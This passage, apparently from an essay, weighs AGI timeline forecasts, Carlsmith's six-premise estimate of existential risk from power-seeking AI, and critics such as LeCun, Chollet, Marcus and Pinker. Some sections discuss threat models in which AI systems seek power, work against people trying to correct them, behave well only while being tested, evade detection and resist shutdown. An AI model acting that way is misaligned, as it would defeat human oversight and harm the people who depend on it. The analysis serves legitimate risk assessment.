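The date of 2030 comes from expected limits on the growth of computing power and the number of researchers. Todd expected a leading training run to cost about $10 billion by 2028. Another tenfold increase would cost hundreds of billions and might need chips that use 40% of US electricity, and a further tenfold increase would cost trillions. The supply of new researchers will also run short. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Epoch AI expects runs to reach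 their maximum sensible length, about nine months, around 2027. Todd concludes that between about 2028 and 2032, either AI will be good enough to pay for its own growth and do some of the research, or progress will slow. He calls this roughly a 50/50 bet, though his estimate of the first outcome varies between 30% and 80% "depending on the day". He thinks anyone who gives AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving before 2030 is clearly overconfident.

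Todd also sets out what he considers the best case against this. AI might become superhuman at well-defined tasks but stay poor at long, messy ones, because nobody can check the answers quickly enough to give reinforcement learning much feedback. If most knowledge work is messy, AI would remain a tool. His main reply is that time horizons are growing, but METR measures them on tasks that people can define and score, so the reply is weakest for messy tasks.

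*AI 2027* uses a more demanding threshold: AI that can take over all the coding at a leading company. Lifland and colleagues first estimated when this would happen by extending the time-horizon trend, but by August 2026 they were saying that the method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what time horizon an automated programmer needs, or whether any finite number would do, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend should bend upward. So they added a second method, based on how much extra speed AI gives programmers. If AI makes them 1.5 times as fast, the extra speed is 0.5. They estimate how long this extra speed takes to double, then extend the trend until it reaches the level they expect of a fully automated programmer.

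Most of the simple extrapolations in the team's November update predict a superhuman AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But several use the same company's self-reports or the same outside assessment, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The published version of that assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which Anthropic redacted. So outsiders can check only part of the strongest recent argument for a date as early as 2027.

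### When AI does the research

The second step explains why *AI 2027* predicts a break in the trend rather than a continuation. The *AI 2027* team and two critics, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, agreed in a 2025 Asterisk essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, that AI will behave like other technologies until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and cheaper. The essay argues that as long as AI automates only part of research, the rest becomes the bottleneck. If coding is half of a researcher's work and AI makes it ten times faster, the researcher gets only about 1.8 times as much done (1 ÷ 0.55). Once AI automates every part, human work no longer limits the pace. Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035 at the time of the essay.

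AI research is also a likely place for full automation to come early. Todd points out that the work happens on computers, that AI researchers understand it better than any other job, and that their employers have every reason to automate it. (Whether the gains would then feed on themselves depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.)

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century of progress in a decade. Human research effort grows slowly because training a scientist takes decades, but AI research effort can grow as fast as companies add chips and improve models. Once AI effort rivals human effort, the total would grow far faster than it ever has. This would be dangerous even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, because governments would have a tenth of the usual time to deal with new weapons, new means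 of surveillance and perhaps new kinds of minds. They could not leave every decision to AI advisers, since some decisions would come before the advisers were good enough.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The third step is that some systems will not do what their owners want. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the most careful version of this argument. He contrasts advanced AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread. A capable system with the wrong objectives might work against the people who wanted to correct it, since almost any objective is easier to achieve with more power.

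Carlsmith is concerned with systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion. They make plans toward objectives. And they understand the world well enough to see what gaining or losing power would do for those plans. He asks whether six things will all be true by 2070, and estimates each on the assumption that the earlier ones are:

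| Premise | Carlsmith's probability, 2021 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some of those in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
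| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities he assigns to his premises and gets a 5.1% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, which he rounds to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for cases that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

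Carlsmith's two lowest numbers are for the third and fifth premises. On the third, he thought a perfectly safe system would be very hard to build, but he was much less sure that it would be hard to build one that is safe in the situations it will actually meet. Ordinary testing should expose many problems, and companies have reasons not to sell a product that might act against them. But a system might behave well because it is being tested, or be so profitable that a company sells it despite the risk. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and still very far from the end of human control. Governments could ban or recall the systems after the first disasters, as some countries cut back nuclear power after accidents.

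Carlsmith's argument rests on fewer assumptions than many critics suppose. It does not require AI to be conscious or malicious, and Carlsmith writes that a system need not feel anything like hatred to harm people who stand in its way. It does not treat intelligence as a single quantity, because the first property requires only superior performance at some important tasks. It also does not depend on an intelligence explosion, a single dominant system or any particular date before 2070, although rapid progress would leave less time to correct mistakes. A reader who gives no special weight to future generations could still consider it a disaster if everyone alive lost control.

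The argument depends on systems that plan, developers who deploy them before solving alignment, and a society that fails to recover from the early failures. Someone who thinks useful AI will consist of many narrow tools, none of which plans very far ahead, rejects Carlsmith's second premise. Carlsmith gave that premise a probability of 80% and assigned most of the remaining 20% to the possibility of narrow tools.

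### What happens when the numbers change

Take an imaginary critic who accepts four of Carlsmith's numbers. The critic thinks that testing will catch most dangerous systems, and lowers the third premise from 40% to 10%. The critic also thinks that governments would react strongly to a trillion-dollar disaster, and lowers the fifth from 40% to 15%. The product is then:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.65 × 0.15 × 0.95 ≈ 0.5%

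Two disagreements over premises, neither of them extreme, cut the estimated risk by a factor of ten. Someone who instead raised the probability of both premises to 80% would estimate the risk at 21%, about forty times the critic's figure.

Timelines have much less effect on this calculation. If AI progress since 2021 has made the first premise certain, and nothing else changes, Carlsmith's 5.1% rises only to 7.9%. A critic and an effective altruist could argue for years about whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050 while barely addressing why they disagree about catastrophe by 2070. An early date matters mainly for the later premises, because it leaves less time for safety work.

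Yudkowsky's objection to multiplying many stages applies here, and Carlsmith accepts part of it. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise tends to lower the final estimate. The catastrophe could also happen if one premise were false. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. As a check, Carlsmith reworked the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises and wanted his numbers to be consistent.

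The opposite complaint is that a single premise can contain several steps, and catastrophe is avoided if any of them fails. For example, the fifth premise might require AI systems to avoid detection, to overcome other AI systems working for people, and to survive a determined attempt to shut them down. If each step had a 50% chance given the ones before, the premise's probability would be 12.5% instead of 40%, and the total probability would fall to 1.6%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separately lists one such requirement, that some systems know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. This requirement now offers little reassurance because, according to Todd, models could already answer questions about whether they were being trained by 2025.

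Both complaints are fair, and they would move the estimate in opposite directions. Carlsmith's low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. He also acknowledged that he had discussed the subject mostly with friends and colleagues who already worried about it. The 5% is best read as a record of how much Carlsmith doubted each premise, which lets critics say which number they think is wrong.

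### The range of opinion

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, are the most pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They think that training gives no precise control over the goals a system ends up with, and that there would be no second try. They rely on these claims rather than on multiplying the probabilities of a series of premises. Christiano, who has usually been more moderate, gives the soonest warning. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause.

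Alexander is in between. He put the risk at about one in three in a 2023 blog post. Ord's one in ten is close to Carlsmith's later figure, but Ord's estimate covers unaligned AI over the next century, while Carlsmith's covers only power-seeking systems and stops at 2070.

Other people in or near the movement doubt particular steps of the argument. In June 2025, two months after publishing Todd's article, 80,000 Hours (2025) gave reasons to expect a longer path to AGI and said there was a good chance it would not arrive by 2030. Barnett, the co-founder of Mechanize, holds almost the opposite view. He expects AI to become vastly more powerful than people and to pursue its own goals, but doubts that AI systems would unite against humanity, that society would fail to respond, or that human disempowerment would be as bad as effective altruists assume. Evidence of rapid progress does not answer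 these doubts, which concern the last three premises.

MacAskill accepts that the transition to AGI should be a central concern but puts the risk of AI takeover well below some colleagues' estimates. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* he argues that neglected problems, including coups by people who control AI, mass persuasion and the treatment of digital minds, are together at least as important as technical alignment and the risk of engineered pandemics. Carlsmith's 5% estimate does not cover these neglected problems. MacAskill also sees a reasonable chance that better-than-human AI will not arrive within ten years, and he plans to reconsider his present focus after five years.

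## The machine-learning researchers' case that present methods lack something essential

Todd assumes in his forecast that more computing power and better training will keep adding the kind of ability AGI needs. Three-quarters of the researchers in the AAAI survey doubted that scaling would be enough. Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, François Chollet and Gary Marcus are the best-known critics who have said what they think is missing, and each names something different.

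### LeCun: text is too narrow

LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after 12 years, to start AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), a company in Paris. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports that he considers LLMs useful but doesn't think they will lead to real intelligence. In *World Models*, the slides of a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) asks why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win at the Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear a dinner table. A ten-year-old can clear a table without training, and a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours.

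Part of his explanation is that text carries too little information about the world. By his count, a typical LLM trains on about 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. A person reading nine hours a day would need 400,000 years to get through it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which two million optic-nerve fibres have each delivered about a byte a second. That comes to 1.1 × 10^14 bytes, slightly more than the LLM's training data.

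Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, though. Most of what a child sees at one moment is nearly identical to what the child saw a moment earlier, and LeCun's own designs deliberately discard most visual detail. Children born blind also grow up intelligent, but they still move, touch things and find out what happens. This may be a better reason than the byte count to think text is not enough. The test is whether systems that learn from video and physical action acquire abilities that LLMs lack. LLMs did learn from text what happens to an object on a table when the table is pushed, which LeCun had thought impossible, but they are much further from being able to do physical tasks such as setting a table.

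### LeCun: errors compound

LeCun's best-known argument is mathematical. An LLM writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is then:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token independently has a 1% chance of making an answer wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens about 0.004% of the time. LeCun concluded that models that generate text one token at a time are "doomed".

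LeCun's arithmetic is right, but it depends on strong assumptions. His slide, as PPC Land quotes it, includes the words "assuming independence of errors", and Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, notes that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, adds that the formula requires the error rate to be the same at every position and every error to be permanent.

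The assumption that errors are permanent matters most. Suppose a model still has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, but after going wrong has a 10% chance at each later step of correcting the error. In the long run it will be free of error 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91% of the time, and that figure is the same after 1,000 steps as after 100.

Many tokens also hardly matter. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements suggesting that only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend heavily on distant context. If 90 of a text's 1,000 tokens are critical and each has a 1% error rate, the chance of getting all of them right is about 40%. That chance would still fall exponentially with length if the number of critical tokens grew in proportion to the text. Arbuzov and colleagues suspect that the number grows more slowly, but they acknowledge that nobody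 has yet measured all the parts of their model on one benchmark.

Models sometimes fail to notice their own mistakes. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, describe how models reliably fix an error when somebody else appears to have made it, yet miss the same error in their own output. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026), which proposes a method for erasing and rewriting faulty segments, likewise treats a model's inability to undo early errors as a weakness of writing token by token. A model therefore does much better with an outside check. A coding agent can run its code and see whether it fails. In mathematics, a program such as Lean can reject an invalid step in a proof, and the model can try again.

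Results from 2026 rule out the simple version of LeCun's argument. METR estimated in March that one model could complete about half of software tasks that take a person 12 hours. If such a task took 100,000 tokens and no error could be repaired, succeeding half the time would require an error rate of about seven in a million per token. The computer-checked proof that solved a Millennium Prize problem in September is also far too long and exacting for a process that makes a permanent error in 1% of its tokens. Either errors have become extremely rare or the systems recover from them, and probably both.

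But these results come from software and mathematics, where checking is easy. No tool like Lean can check a company's strategy or a diplomat's negotiating plan, and a mistake may not show for years, so the argument still has some force there. Miranda suggests comparing how success falls with length under the original formula and under a model that allows recovery from errors. Making that comparison on tasks without an automatic checker would be a fair test of how much of LeCun's claim still holds.

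The critics' compounding formula also underlies Todd's hotel-booking example, in which raising reliability from 90% to 99% a step greatly improves the chance of success. LeCun applies the formula to longer tasks at a roughly fixed error rate, while Todd applies it to a fixed task as the error rate falls.

### LeCun: planning needs a world model

LeCun also thinks that LLM agents can't really plan, because they go straight from a situation to an action without being able to predict the action's effect. In his view, a proper planner uses a world model to search for the sequence of actions whose predicted outcome comes closest to the goal.

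That description fits recent agents poorly, since they write out plans, compare options and change course. When they work on software, they can often run a program and look at the result, which is better than predicting it. This works when trying something is quick and easy to undo, which is rarely true of driving or handling glassware. So LeCun may well have identified a serious obstacle to robotics, but it is much less clear that the obstacle applies to AI research, most of which happens on computers.

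His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns an image into a list of numbers that represents the scene. A second network, the predictor, takes this list and a proposed action and predicts the list for the next moment. A program that generates video has to predict every pixel, but JEPA's training compares only the lists, so the encoder can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact movement of each leaf on a tree. The encoder could learn to give every image the same list, which would make the predictions accurate but useless. Developers prevent this by adding a penalty that keeps the lists varied.

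To plan, the system encodes its present view and an image of the goal as lists of numbers. It then adjusts a series of imagined actions until the predicted final list is as close as possible to the goal's list.

LeCun also wants such models to work at several levels. For example, someone in a New York office who wants to be in Paris first plans to reach the airport and catch a plane, then works out how to get downstairs and find a taxi. Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, built a system like this in *H-JEPA* (2026). The top level predicts further ahead in less detail and passes subgoals down. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal 18% of the time with one level and 73% with three, and planning with three levels used less computing power. A fourth level brought no further gain. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, three levels did badly, probably because the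 training recordings were too short. The group also compared the system's plans with movements recorded in videos of real robots, but no physical robot carried out the plans.

Zhang and colleagues cite compounding prediction errors as a reason to use several levels. A world model that predicts many small steps in a row feeds each prediction into the next, as an LLM does. Compounding errors are therefore a problem for step-by-step prediction in general, and LeCun's alternative has to overcome them too.

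AMI Labs has $1.03 billion to pursue this work, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) describes another October project, RoboJEPA, which has up to 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on several kinds of robot. Its developers say planning improves predictably with more computing power. If others can replicate this, LeCun's approach may also benefit from scaling. So far the company has made progress on problems it considers central, but it has not shown a system with anything close to the breadth of an LLM.

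### Sutton: imitation is not learning from experience

Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that LLMs learn to predict what a person would say, whereas animals learn from the results of their own actions. In his view, a model that predicts text has no goal in the world, so nothing that happens after it produces an output can show that the output was a mistake.

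Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Enthusiasts of scaling often quote Sutton, and many people took LLMs as confirmation of his argument. But Sutton thinks LLMs may become another example of the methods that lose, because they depend so heavily on what people have already written.

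Developers now use reinforcement learning on LLMs, so the models learn from the results of their own attempts. Sutton's objection to pure imitation therefore no longer describes the best systems.

Some researchers argue that models need continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. A deployed model usually keeps the same parameters however many mistakes it makes. It can keep notes and reread them, but that is a bit like giving a new employee a thick handover file every morning. An employee who has spent six months in a job has also acquired habits and judgement that are hard to write down.

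An experiment could test how much this matters by giving an AI agent and a new employee the same job for six months, allowing the agent to keep notes but not to retrain, and comparing how much each improves. If the agent improved as much as the employee, good notes would be an adequate substitute for retraining. If it stayed at its first-day level on the parts of the job that nobody had written down, Sutton would have a strong case. Even then, a company could retrain its models every few months on records of their work, which would be slower than human learning but might be fast enough for many jobs.

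### Chollet: intelligence is learning efficiency

In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, over a range of tasks, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. If one chess player needs 100 games to reach a certain standard and another needs 100,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition, even though they now play equally well. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data.

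Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure this. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and most are easy for people. Each has its own rule, so memorizing old answers should not help.

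LLMs did badly on the first ARC-AGI puzzles for five years. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% within a $10,000 spending limit, and 88% with 172 times as much computing. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of similar puzzles, came out in 2025. The best systems scored below 10% at first and reached 29% within months. In February 2026, a version of Google's Gemini 3 scored 85%, at about $14 a puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small video games. Players have to discover the rules and the aim, and their score depends on how few actions they take. People could solve all the games, but the leading AI systems scored below 1% at launch. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from under 10% to 85% in about a year, so the low launch scores on ARC-AGI-3 are weak evidence about how long it will stay hard for AI systems.

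Someone who expects AGI soon can point out that models have twice overcome the weakness Chollet identified. Chollet can answer that passing the tests was never meant to show that AGI had been achieved, and that he can still design tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. Cost per puzzle is also an imperfect measure of intelligence as he defines it, because it leaves out the data used in training. Developers can generate millions of similar puzzles and train models on them, in which case a high score partly reflects that training. ARC-AGI-3 would be a better test if developers had never seen anything like its games, but this is harder to ensure once a test is famous.

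Chollet has changed his estimate of when AGI will arrive more than his definition of it. In 2024 he said that OpenAI's success had set back progress toward AGI, because it drew researchers toward LLMs and discouraged companies from publishing. Later that year he called o3 a breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. During 2025 he shortened his estimate for AGI from about ten years to about five. He expects program synthesis to supply what is missing. In this method, a system searches for a short program that fits the examples, then runs it on new cases.

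Many effective altruists reply that learning efficiency may be the wrong thing to ask about. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued that a collection of narrower systems could transform the century if together they automated scientific and technological progress. Such a collection might learn very inefficiently and fail to meet Chollet's definition. Chollet's argument bears on risk only if research requires the kind of efficient learning he describes. This is plausible, because researchers constantly face unfamiliar problems, but the mathematical results of 2026 show that AI can do at least some original research without learning as efficiently as people do.

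### Marcus: failure outside the training data

Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases like those they trained on and fail on others. In an early experiment, he trained simple networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. A person would quickly see that the rule is to copy the input. Given odd numbers, the networks still ended their answers in 0, because they had learned a pattern in the examples and not the rule.

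He thinks LLMs have a far richer version of the same fault. In 2025, researchers at Apple tested "reasoning" models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The models' success rate collapsed as the number of discs grew, even when the researchers supplied the method for solving it. This is worrying evidence, since following a known procedure should be easier than finding one. However, ten discs need at least 1,023 moves, and plenty of people who understand the method would make a mistake if they had to write out every move. A model with access to a computer can write a short program that gets every move right.

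Marcus's remedy is a hybrid that combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. A model that writes and runs a program is arguably such a hybrid already. If so, Marcus was partly right about the remedy but wrong about how far away it was. LeCun rejects the remedy, and he and the philosopher Jacob Browning have argued that symbolic reasoning can emerge inside neural networks without a separate system.

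New proofs are harder for Marcus to explain than high exam scores, because a proof of an open problem can't have been in the training data. A critic can still say that it resembles thousands of proofs that were. This may be true, but nobody outside the companies knows exactly what the models trained on, so it is easy to call a task familiar because a model succeeded at it, or unfamiliar because it failed. To test the critic's claim, somebody would have to choose a list of unfamiliar tasks in advance and keep it secret, because otherwise it is not clear what AI could do that would count against the claim.

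### Bouchard's case to effective altruists

Most of these arguments appeared in lectures, papers and interviews that were not aimed at effective altruists. Yarrow Bouchard, who once helped run a university EA group, has put them to effective altruists directly in a long series of EA Forum posts. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (Bouchard, 2025, originally titled *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence*) puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under one in 1,000. A later edit to the post puts the chance by the end of 2034 at below one in 5,000.

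The main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. It first imitated human games, then practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard generously assumes that a human professional has played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, which amounts to about 23 years of play. By that estimate, people learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast as AlphaStar. They also keep learning. Some top players suspect that AlphaStar's results levelled off because opponents who met it repeatedly found its weaknesses, while its own skills stayed fixed.

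Bouchard gives five reasons why scaling won't make up the difference:

1. Toby Ord calculated that extending the recent growth in reinforcement learning for one more generation of models would take five times the world's yearly electricity.
2. AI can't yet learn from video in the way LLMs learn from text.
3. Many skills leave almost no data. There are very few recordings of psychotherapy, for example, because the sessions are private.
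4. Real jobs change, and workers have to adapt to the changes after seeing only a few examples.
5. Models generalize poorly even where they have plenty of data.

Two weeks later she published a list of six unsolved problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. She said LLMs had made no progress on any of them, and that reaching AGI would take as long as solving all six.

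Later events have undermined the fifth reason. Bouchard supported it by asking why no LLM had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, and she doubted that a millionfold increase in computing and data would change this. Within a year, AI had solved famous open problems. By the autumn of 2026, in *Invitation for bets*, she accepted that LLMs had become important in programming and some kinds of mathematical research, but saw these as niches that suit them unusually well. That position is reasonable but much weaker than her original claim.

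Her comparison with AlphaStar has a different problem. AlphaStar was built for one game and had no general knowledge to draw on, whereas a person comes to StarCraft already knowing what a building, an army and a plan are. LeCun's byte count supports this point, since by his estimate a small child has already taken in more data than an LLM. If people learn new tasks quickly because of that earlier experience, an LLM's initial training might help it in a similar way, and the fair comparison is how many more examples each then needs to learn a new task. LLMs can often pick up a simple one from a few examples in a prompt. The gap is probably still large for complex skills, but the figure of 2,500 doesn't measure it.

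David Mathers of the Forecasting Research Institute mainly objected to her confidence. He thought AGI was probably about 25 years away and agreed that scaling alone was unlikely to produce it. But the institute's expert panel had given a median answer of 23% for a scenario of very rapid progress by 2030, and he thought this should raise the estimate of anyone who had started from almost zero. He also pointed out that better algorithms, as well as more computing power, had driven recent progress, and that nobody knew how much computing power AGI would need. If nobody knows this, Ord's calculation can't show that the required amount is out of reach.

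Bouchard found real faults in the survey. It asked what share of the panel would eventually choose the rapid scenario as the best match among three, not how likely the scenario was. She also thought that even the "slow" scenario was too close to AGI, partly because it assumed AI would handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. METR's estimate a few months later makes that assumption look less far-fetched, although METR's test tasks are tidier than freelance work.

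Another commenter, Matrice, said that people who expect AGI soon already know about these problems, and that *AI 2027* includes continual learning under the name "online learning". Bouchard answered that a scenario in which researchers solve a problem on schedule is not evidence that they will. She added that continual learning was not her main objection, since a system could learn continually and still learn thousands of times too slowly. She was right on both points, and nobody in the thread gave a detailed answer on data efficiency. Her argument about data efficiency remains her best, and effective altruists with short timelines should say what improvement they expect and why.

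Some of Bouchard's offers to bet would test the wider claim. She is willing to bet that within three years North America still won't have 100,000 cars that can drive themselves anywhere, and has made a similar offer about autonomous humanoid robots in homes. These tasks need sight, planning and quick adaptation, which are close to what she and LeCun say is missing. If she lost, that would be strong evidence against them both, but a win would be weaker evidence about AI that works only on computers.

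### Other routes to the same danger

These critics are much less sure that AGI is distant than people who quote them often suggest.

| Critic | What is missing | Own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | World models and planning | At least a decade and probably much more; five to ten years only if everything goes well |
| Sutton | Learning from experience | A 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030 |
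| Chollet | Efficient learning of new skills | About five years, as of 2025 |
| Marcus | Explicit symbols and rules | Perhaps 10 to 20 years |

The forecasts depend on conflicting remedies. LeCun advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning except as a last resort, while Sutton considers it central. At most one of the four can have the whole answer, so each forecast deserves some suspicion. But LeCun says there is "no question that machines will eventually surpass humans", and none of the four thinks that human-level AI is impossible. Their dates overlap with the range from the late 2020s to the 2040s that Alexander described, except that Bouchard declines to guess whether AGI is 30 or 120 years away.

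If AGI needs a new idea, its date also becomes harder to predict. Computing power grows at a rate that researchers can track, but someone might have the idea next year or not for decades. Companies could then use the chips and data centres they had already built for LLMs, so progress could be more sudden than the scaling forecasts suggest.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how AGI might resemble the brain, expects LLMs to level off before they reach AGI, but he still fears that AGI will be catastrophic. He has pointed out on the EA Forum that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and later Bostrom and Yudkowsky worried about intelligent machines long before LLMs existed, so the worry can't depend on LLMs. He complains that most people in AI safety nevertheless act as if LLMs will lead to AGI.

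The critics' proposed replacements may be more worrying than LLMs. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that plan toward objectives and understand how gaining power would affect those plans. LeCun wants to build a machine that searches for the actions that best achieve an objective, using a model of what each action will do, though he believes built-in guardrails would keep it safe. Sutton wants one that pursues rewards and never stops learning. Both fit Carlsmith's description more closely than a text predictor does. Moving to LeCun's design could also make dangerous intentions harder to spot, because a JEPA plans with lists of numbers, whereas LLM agents do much of their reasoning in words that people can read.

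Bouchard argues that nobody can usefully prepare for a technology whose basic design is unknown. She compares today's spending on AGI safety to paying philosophers in the 1920s to prevent social media addiction. If LLMs are a dead end, this is a good objection to research that applies only to them, such as reading a chatbot's written reasoning. It is weaker against work on how any goal-directed system might go wrong, and weaker still against laws and institutions that could respond to whatever design succeeds.

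## The cognitive scientists' case that intelligence is not a single quantity

LeCun, Sutton, Chollet and Marcus each think that AI lacks something it could one day have. Other critics, many of them psychologists, cognitive scientists and philosophers, doubt that "smarter than human" has a clear meaning. They see a mind as a collection of mechanisms suited to particular problems, and point out that even an excellent mechanism can learn some things only by observation and experiment. If sound, some of their arguments would mean that AGI cannot be built, while others would mean only that it will take longer or should be called something else.

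### Intelligence as a set of gadgets

Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, attacked the idea of superintelligence in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He thought people who feared it imagined intelligence as an elixir that could solve any problem in a large enough dose. Knowledge, he argued, comes from proposing explanations and testing them against the world, and a faster computer does not remove the need for testing.

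*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) includes an essay in which Pinker makes the case more fully, along with a reply. Pinker defines intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". By this definition, a basketball strategy can be clever for a team that wants to win and stupid for one that wants to lose, and a good play under professional rules may be bad under college rules. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and sees no reason why the best program for driving a car should also be good at babysitting. He predicts that engineers will produce "better and better gadgets" but no superintelligence.

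Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, admitted he had no definition of superintelligence but offered the example of a computer simulating Einstein's brain at a thousand times its original speed. Given the physics of 1904, the simulation would discover special relativity in hours and general relativity a few days later. Together with sped-up copies of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and many others, it would soon do most of the world's important thinking. Nobody expects engineers to build AGI this way, but the example describes a superhuman intellect without treating intelligence as a quantity.

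Pinker answered that Einstein was wrong about quantum physics and naive about world government, so a faster Einstein would produce bad ideas sooner as well as good ones. He added that a thousandfold speed-up is negligible in a search through all possible theories, because their number grows exponentially with their complexity. Aaronson replied that the simulated Einstein would have Einstein's talent for finding promising theories as well as the extra speed.

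Pinker's point about experiments is harder to answer. Faster thinking doesn't speed up particle accelerators or clinical trials. If scientists spend half their time thinking and half waiting for results, thinking a thousand times faster only about doubles their output. This argument concerns how soon AI could transform physics or medicine, and doesn't show that AGI is impossible. It also has little force in mathematics, where researchers usually don't have to wait for experiments.

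In a second exchange with Aaronson, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. He argued that anyone can define "superpower" as flight, X-ray vision and great strength, and would recognize it in a real Superman, but no single kind of body produces all of these. Aaronson imagined a 19th-century sceptic making the same argument about the computer, asking why one device should send messages, play music, keep a calendar and do difficult sums. Each task was hard, as the sceptic thought, but a single machine could do them all.

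In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) again describes any intelligent system as a mechanism that is good at some problems and not at others. In the satirical commentary *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Robbins (2026) credits Pinker's longer essay that November with the same contrast between a mechanism and an elixir.

In his October reply, Alexander brings up Pinker's earlier doubts about AI progress. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would stop making the blunders Marcus had collected, such as failing to add one trophy to two. In 2023 he doubted that ChatGPT would improve exponentially. Those doubts don't follow from his definition of intelligence, so their failure doesn't refute it. But he also expected separate gadgets for separate jobs, and that expectation has held up poorly. A single model still can't babysit, but it can now translate, write software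 and prove theorems.

### The general factor

Alexander's other argument relies on a finding from Pinker's own field, that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904, and psychologists call the statistical factor behind it *g*. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50 between human tests, with *g* accounting for 40% to 50% of the differences in scores. Alexander cites studies that found similar factors in rats, primates and birds, and says that AI models that are better at translation are also better at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

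Pinker accepts *g* as a measure of how people differ but thinks it is irrelevant to AI. He compares it to an overall score in the pentathlon. Good swimmers may tend to be good at fencing and shooting, but this does not explain how bodies work or show that a "superathlete" is possible. He also points out that since the 1970s simple programs have been able to beat people at parts of IQ tests, such as recalling strings of digits.

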